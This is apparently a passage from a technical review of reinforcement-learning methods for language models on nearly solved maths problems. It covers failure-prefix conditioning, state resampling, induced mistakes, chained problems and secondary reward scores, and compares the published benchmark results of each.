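The pressure towards sound reasoning weakens when flawed reasoning usually reaches the right answer. Suppose half the rollouts are sound and always correct, and the other half are flawed but correct 98 percent of the time. The success rate is 99 percent, and the average advantages are +0.10 for sound rollouts and −0.10 for flawed ones, compared with +1 and −1 if flawed reasoning never gave the right answer. Most groups of eight rollouts would be all correct and provide no signal. The remaining pressure comes entirely from the 2 percent of flawed rollouts that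 fail. Rewarding every correct answer in the all-correct groups would reinforce sound and flawed reasoning alike.

Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training run on Qwen2.5-32B and used a smaller reasoning model to judge whether each solution was sound. The share of sound solutions among correct answers rose from the first steps through the end of the run, on both easy and hard training problems. On AIME 2024, CoT-Pass@K, their stricter version of pass@k, improved within 20 steps.

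After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy training problems correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial fraction of those correct answers still had flawed reasoning. By then, the outcome reward provided little training signal on these problems. The run also trained on harder problems, which may explain improvements in reasoning on the easy ones. The judge also makes mistakes, so Wen and colleagues had it check each solution several times and compared strict and lenient ways of combining the verdicts.

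### Overtraining on solved problems

Chen and colleagues, who developed the BBG weighting, argue that updates on solved problems are the main reason models lose rare solutions. They call this overtraining, which means continuing to train on a problem after doing so has stopped improving the measure of interest. For pass@256, that point comes at a success rate of only a few percent.

In a 20-pass run on MATH, the share of groups with at least seven of eight rollouts correct rose from 16.0 to 64.3 percent. Between the fifth and last passes, the success rate on training problems rose from 68.7 to 77.1 percent, while accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at around 72 percent. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) similarly reports that a higher training reward brought only a marginal advantage on test problems.

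Chen and colleagues wanted to find out which updates lowered pass@256. They compared their run on all-wrong groups, which had raised it, with separate runs on groups with exactly one, four or eight correct rollouts. Pass@256 tended to fall further as the number of correct rollouts rose.

They also removed the most successful groups from otherwise normal training. These runs gave correct answers a reduced weight, following Zhu and colleagues. Averaged over MATH-500, OlympiadBench, Minerva Math and AIME 2025, their results come to:

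| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 31.2% | 77.2% |
| All groups, 20 passes | 40.9% | 74.8% |
| All groups, stopped after 5 passes | 38.9% | 76.7% |
| Without groups that had 8 of 8 correct | 38.6% | 78.1% |
| Without groups that had 6 or more correct | 39.1% | 76.8% |

Dropping the all-correct groups brought pass@256 back above the untrained model's level but lowered pass@1 by 2.3 points. Most of that drop came from Minerva Math, where accuracy fell from 38.9 to 32.6 percent. Updates on fully solved problems apparently helped the model answer other problems in a single attempt.

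It is less clear whether the updates improved the model's reasoning. Minerva's scores are unusually sensitive to how a model presents its answers, and Chen and colleagues think that part of the benefit of short training runs comes from better presentation. The updates may also have made the model give its most common answer more often, which raises pass@1 on problems where that answer is right and lowers pass@256 by making other answers rarer.

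This kind of sharpening can spread between problems even when the reinforced answer is wrong. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on single MATH-500 problems, with rewards based on the model's confidence instead of an answer key. On all six training problems, the answers that got the highest rewards were mostly wrong. The model still went from wrong to right on two problems it had not trained on, where it happened to be more confident in the correct answer.

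## How can a nearly solved problem still teach?

When a model solves a problem in nearly every attempt, reinforcing the correct answers does little because the updates almost cancel. The model can still learn from its failures, but ordinary sampling produces few of them. A trainer can make failures more common by starting rollouts at points where the model tends to go wrong, by sampling differently, or by making the problem harder. The trainer can also rank the correct answers by something other than correctness.

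### Starting from a failed attempt

POPE and PrefixRL make a hard problem easier by supplying the opening of a correct solution. Kim and colleagues do the reverse. Their method, failure-prefix conditioning, makes an easy problem harder by supplying the opening of a wrong attempt:

1. Sample 128 rollouts on every training problem and keep the problems with 121 to 127 correct ones.
2. Take one wrong rollout from each of these problems and cut it at 10, 20 and so on up to 90 percent of its length.
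3. Let the model continue 32 times from each cut, and keep the prefix from which it succeeds closest to half the time.
4. Train on the problems with these prefixes attached, using the ordinary pass-or-fail reward.

Suppose the model solves a problem 95 percent of the time, and the trainer finds a prefix from which it succeeds 50 percent of the time. With groups of 16 rollouts, the two starting points compare as follows:

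| | From the problem alone | From the failure prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per group | 0.8 | 8 |
| Groups with no signal | 44% | 0.003% |
| Strength of the average update, p(1 − p) | 0.0475 | 0.25 |

The prefix makes the average update about five times as strong. For a problem that the model solves 127 times in 128, the update would be 32 times as strong.

The model will almost never write that exact prefix again, so the method works only if the model learns to recover from similar mistakes. Suppose 10 percent of attempts begin with a mistake, and the model recovers from half of these and always succeeds otherwise. Its success rate is then 95 percent. If training raises the recovery rate to 80 percent, the success rate rises to 98 percent.

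### Failure prefixes compared with new problems

Kim and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which already answered the 7,500 MATH training problems correctly in 82.6 percent of its attempts. It solved 2,455 of them in all 128 attempts and 2,147 in 121 to 127 attempts. They classed the other 2,898, which it solved in 120 or fewer, as unsaturated. Every run used Dr. GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem and a limit of 8,000 tokens. One run used 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty, which the model solved about half the time. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, including MATH-500 and HMMT 2025.

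| Training problems | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 40.6% |
| All 7,500 MATH problems | 40.9% |
| 2,147 saturated problems | 40.7% |
| 2,147 new medium-difficulty problems | 44.0% |
| 2,147 saturated problems with failure prefixes | 44.5% |
| 2,898 unsaturated problems | 41.7% |
| Unsaturated problems plus failure prefixes | 42.3% |

Training on failure prefixes worked about as well as training on new problems of medium difficulty. The failure-prefix run scored 44.5 percent, half a point higher, but that lead is not meaningful because raising the token limit for the medium-difficulty problems to 12,000 brought that run to 44.4 percent. Counting the prefix towards the 8,000-token limit lowered the failure-prefix score to 44.3 percent. The 44.5 percent is also the highest point on the run's benchmark curve, so it probably slightly overstates the run's performance.

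Adding the unsaturated problems made the result worse, although they helped when used alone. Kim and colleagues suspect that many of them soon became saturated and then contributed little. The prefixed problems also made up only 43 percent of the mixture, so the model probably trained on them less.

The choice of prefix mattered little. Prefixes chosen for a success rate of 25 percent gave 44.2 percent, and those chosen for 75 percent gave 43.9 percent. Using the first half of every wrong attempt as the prefix, without measuring the success rate, gave 44.3 percent.

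### Better recovery, less adherence

To find out what the model had learned, Kim and colleagues took 131 MATH-500 problems that every model in their comparison solved on some attempts and failed on others. They then had each model continue from the first 30 percent of its own wrong and correct attempts.

| Training | No prefix | After a wrong opening | After a correct opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
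| Saturated problems | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| New medium-difficulty problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Failure prefixes | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

Failure-prefix training made the model much better at recovering from a bad start, while training on new problems did not. But after a correct start, the model scored almost 5 points lower than it had before failure-prefix training. It had apparently learned to depart from its earlier reasoning even when that reasoning was sound.

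Kim and colleagues call this a mild trade-off, but it could matter more on nearly solved problems, where most openings are sound. In the example where 10 percent of attempts have faulty openings, better recovery raised the success rate from 95 to 98 percent. That gain would disappear if the model also began to fail after 3.3 percent of sound openings. The 131 test problems had success rates of around 50 percent, so they don't show how large this effect is at 95 percent.

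The benchmark average stopped rising after 600 steps. Kim and colleagues then collected new failures from the trained model and trained for another 600 steps, which raised the average to 45.0 percent. Continuing with the old prefixes never raised it above 44.5 percent. The half-point difference is small, but it fits the idea that prefixes lose their value once the model has learned to recover from them.

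### The price of finding failures

Sampling 128 rollouts on all 7,500 problems took 3.32 billion tokens, and testing the cuts took another 1.94 billion. Together, sampling and testing produced almost 1.6 million rollouts. If Kim and colleagues' batch size of 160 refers to rollouts, the first 600 training steps needed at most 96,000 rollouts.

Most of this computation is avoidable. The trainer can start with 16 rollouts per problem, continue only where all 16 are correct, and stop at the first failure. Kim and colleagues estimate that this would reduce the first stage to 0.64 billion tokens. Cutting every attempt at a fixed fraction of its length removes the second stage.

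The search for failures still takes more tokens as the model improves. The rollouts in the first stage averaged about 3,500 tokens. At that length, finding one failure would take about 350,000 tokens at a success rate of 99 percent and 3.5 million at 99.9 percent. With 128 attempts at 99.9 percent, the chance of finding any failure is only 12 percent, so the method tends to miss the problems closest to being fully solved.

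A larger group is more likely to contain a failure, but the number of failures per thousand rollouts stays the same. A group of 512 contains at least one failure 99.4 percent of the time at a success rate of 99 percent, and 40 percent of the time at 99.9 percent. Under Dr. GRPO, a larger group makes the update on a problem less noisy without making it much stronger.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, did find a benefit from groups of 512 answers. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores had levelled off after 3,000 steps with groups of 16. Training with the larger groups raised its mathematics scores again, whereas further training with groups of 16 lowered them. They attribute the gain to larger groups missing fewer of the rare correct answers. Larger groups also used the hardware more efficiently and nearly doubled the rate of generation. However, the training covered a broad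 mixture of tasks and dropped groups in which every answer was correct, so it doesn't test learning from nearly solved problems.

*Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) ran a more direct test. It selected 7,200 MATH problems that a partly trained Qwen3-4B-Base had solved in every rollout, and sampled each problem up to 32 times until a wrong answer appeared. Training on the resulting groups of answers raised the average on six benchmarks only from 22.2 to 22.6 percent. If a model solves a problem 99 percent of the time, 32 attempts will include a failure only 28 percent of the time.

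### Choosing where to restart

Failure-prefix conditioning restarts the model at a point where its success is uncertain. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, ask which starting points are best in general. Let s be any point in an attempt, d(s) how often the policy reaches it, and σ(s) the standard deviation of the reward from there. For a fixed number of samples, the gradient estimate is least noisy if the trainer samples starting points in proportion to

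μ(s) ∝ d(s) · σ(s)

Statisticians use the same rule, called Neyman allocation, to divide a survey's sample among groups of people. With a pass-or-fail reward, σ is √(p(1 − p)), so the rule favours points that the policy reaches often and from which it succeeds about half the time. The derivation assumes that gradients are about the same size everywhere, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The exact method also reweights the samples by d(s)/μ(s), so that the choice of starting points doesn't change the training objective.

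In the example with faulty openings in 10 percent of attempts, the beginning of the problem gets a weight of 1 × 0.218, a faulty opening gets 0.1 × 0.5, and a sound opening gets zero. If these are the only starting points, the rule starts about one rollout in five from the faulty opening. Failure-prefix conditioning starts every rollout there and doesn't correct for how rarely the model makes such mistakes. This may partly explain why the model became less likely to stick with sound openings.

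The practical version, variance-driven state resampling (VSR), can't compute these quantities exactly. It stores prefixes from the policy's recent successful attempts and estimates the success rate from each as

p̂ = p₀ + α(1 − p₀)

where p₀ is the success rate from the beginning of the problem and α is the fraction of the attempt that the prefix contains. It then draws prefixes in proportion to √(p̂(1 − p̂)) and skips the reweighting.

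This shortcut suits only hard problems. If p₀ is 1 percent, a prefix halfway through gets an estimate of about 50 percent and a high priority. If p₀ is 99 percent, every prefix gets an estimate of at least 99 percent, so VSR would rarely choose any of them.

Wang and colleagues tested it on tasks that the models usually failed. In BabyAI, the model carries out instructions in a simulated grid of rooms, and Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle. The baseline was GiGPO, a method for agents related to GRPO.

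| Model and task | GiGPO | GiGPO with VSR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, BabyAI | 30.4% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Sokoban | 12.7% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, BabyAI | 42.9% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Sokoban | 21.5% | 25.9% |

Most of the first gain came simply from restarting partway through. Choosing stored prefixes at random gave an average of 44.0 percent over three runs, compared with 48.2 percent with the variance rule.

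For hard mathematics problems, the initial prefixes came from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 19.1 percent on six benchmarks with VSR and 15.4 percent with GRPO, and two-thirds of that difference came from MATH-500. It averaged 17.1 percent with a fixed set of DeepSeek-R1 prefixes, drawn at random. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended at 37.6 percent, barely above its untrained score of 37.2 percent.

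VSR leaves out failed attempts because the model rarely recovers from them on hard problems. In one test, the model succeeded 39.6, 26.0 and 13.0 percent of the time when it continued failed attempts from three increasingly late points. This decline is useful on a nearly solved problem because it gives the trainer a point where the outcome is uncertain.

### Producing failures on purpose

A trainer can also change how the model samples. *Too Correct to Learn* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents Mixed-CUTS, which generates half of each group of answers by ordinary sampling. The other half start normally, but then the model chooses each next token with equal probability from the most likely ones that exceed a minimum probability. If three tokens with probabilities of 90, 7 and 3 percent qualify, each gets a one-third chance. As a result, the model makes more mistakes on easy problems.

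After training on the MATH training set with its thinking mode off, Qwen3-4B scored 41.7 percent on AIME 2025 with Mixed-CUTS and 26.6 percent with GRPO. Its answers also grew longer with Mixed-CUTS, reaching as many as 1,800 tokens, versus about 1,200 with GRPO. Without this training, the model scored 42.1 percent with thinking on, so much of the gain may come from returning to longer reasoning.

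*Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with several others on about 4,300 MATH problems that the untrained model had solved in all eight attempts. The paper's own method asks the model to write incorrect solutions and puts two of them in each group of eight. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks of mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following.

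| Training on saturated problems | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.15% | 35.76% |
| GRPO | 28.93% | 38.74% |
| Higher sampling temperature | 29.74% | 38.05% |
| Mixed-CUTS | 30.91% | 36.79% |
| Wrong solutions written on request | 31.53% | 41.22% |
| Correct solutions with a false final answer | 27.70% | 33.38% |
| Added reward-model score | 29.62% | 40.24% |
| Added score for quality of reasoning | 30.01% | 38.23% |
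| Added score for diversity | 27.97% | 35.11% |

Requested mistakes worked best for both models. Changing only the final answer of a correct solution also creates a difference in reward, but it teaches the model to avoid sound reasoning, and both models scored lower after this training than before it.

Plain GRPO raised the larger model's average by 3 points, whereas Kim and colleagues gained almost nothing from plain training on saturated problems. The selection rule may explain part of the difference. A problem with a 95 percent success rate has a two-thirds chance of being solved in all eight of eight attempts, so Yang and colleagues' training set probably still produced a fair number of real failures.

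Asking a model to make mistakes takes much less compute than searching for the ones it makes naturally, but the mistakes may be different. The model might learn to avoid errors it would hardly ever have made unprompted. The benchmark gains suggest that some of the learning carries over, but they don't show that the model's usual errors became rarer.

### Harder versions of solved problems

Saturated problems can make up most of a dataset. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 MATH problems, the share it solved in every rollout rose to about 75 percent, while only about 5 percent had no successful rollouts. Lu and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b eight times on each of 78,000 problems and found that it solved about 81 percent every time and 6.3 percent never.

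Xu and colleagues reuse nearly solved problems by chaining them. Suppose the answer to one problem is 7, and another problem contains the number 1. The combined problem calls the first answer X, replaces the 1 with Y and states that Y is 6 less than X. The model has to solve the first problem to begin the second, and the final answer is still the second problem's original answer, so the trainer doesn't need a new answer key.

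Chained problems were harder than they would have been if their two parts were independent. JustRL-1.5B, a small reasoning model, solved 88.5 percent of a set of test problems in every attempt, but only 60.0 percent of the chained versions. Independent pairs would have given about 78 percent. Near 100 percent, chaining independent problems would add little difficulty, because two problems with success rates of 99 percent give a combined rate of 98 percent.

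On the 7,200 fully solved problems, training on chains raised the benchmark average from 22.2 to 24.9 percent, while sampling until a failure appeared raised it to 22.6. On the full set of 12,000, training on the original problems gave 28.1 percent, and training on an equal number of chained problems gave 30.3. The average was lower when the prompt contained two unconnected problems (24.8 percent) or revealed the intermediate value (28.0 percent), so the model evidently benefited from having to work out the first answer and use it.

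Other methods generate new problems to train on. *RLVE* (2025) uses programs that generate problems of adjustable difficulty, for example by lengthening a list of numbers to sort, and check the answers automatically. *VeriEvol* (2026) rewrites questions about images to make them harder. Each rewritten question needs a new, separately verified answer. Harder questions and more reliable answers contributed almost independently to the gains.

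Simply asking a strong model for variations may not be enough. In a comparison by Lu and colleagues, training on such variations gave an average of 63.9 percent, compared with 65.3 percent for training on the original problems and 69.2 percent for their more structured method. The original problems included some that the model sometimes solved and some that it never solved, so the result may not apply to saturated problems.

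### Ranking correct answers

If every answer in a group is correct, a trainer can still favor some of them by adding a secondary score s, weighted by λ, so that each reward is 1 + λs. As with partial credit, GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies small differences, so the secondary score determines the whole update on an all-correct group, however small λ is. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a small λ keeps the effect small.

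A secondary score can help only if it measures something useful. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, using scores from a reward model improved on GRPO by 0.7 and 1.5 points for the two models. Using a language model's rating of the reasoning raised the smaller model's results by 1.1 points but lowered the larger one's by 0.5. Rewarding answers for being different from the rest of the group lowered both models' results, by 1.0 and 3.6 points.

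Ranking by length saves tokens but does less to improve reliability. *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (2026) examined a model that writes plans for household robots. Failed plans tended to be longer than successful ones for the same task, but the paper warns that shortening correct plans is unlikely to prevent failures, and that shortening failed ones may remove reasoning the model needs.

### From 99 to 100 percent on the same problems

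Most of these results are scores on other, often harder problems, so they don't show whether the success rate on a problem at 99 percent moves closer to 100. Even on MATH-500, one of the easier benchmarks, failure prefixes raised accuracy from 83.5 to 86.6 percent. Requested mistakes left Qwen3-4B at 70.6 percent, the same as GRPO. A higher average can also come entirely from problems that the model used to fail often.

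Kim and colleagues came close to measuring reliability directly. Before their second round, they again drew 128 samples per training problem, this time from the trained model. They found 2,124 problems with 121 to 127 correct answers, compared with 2,147 before training. Some problems may have moved up to 128 while others moved into the range from below, leaving the total similar. They don't report how many of the original 2,147 problems moved in either direction.

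Those rollouts would be enough to answer the question. The original 2,147 problems have about 275,000 of them, so a 2 percent failure rate would have a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points. A fair comparison would also need a second sample from the untrained model, because the problems were selected using a noisy count. Some of the remaining failures could be marking errors, which training should not remove.

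Pass@k can't replace this measurement, because it approaches 100 percent long before the success rate does. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model can achieve after training.

The closest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues' tests on chains of three problems. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 40.3 percent of these chains after ordinary training and 69.4 percent after training on chains of two. If the three problems in each chain were independent and equally hard, these results would imply success rates of about 74 and 89 percent on each problem. Some of the difference probably comes from familiarity with chained problems, and both per-problem rates are far below 99 percent.
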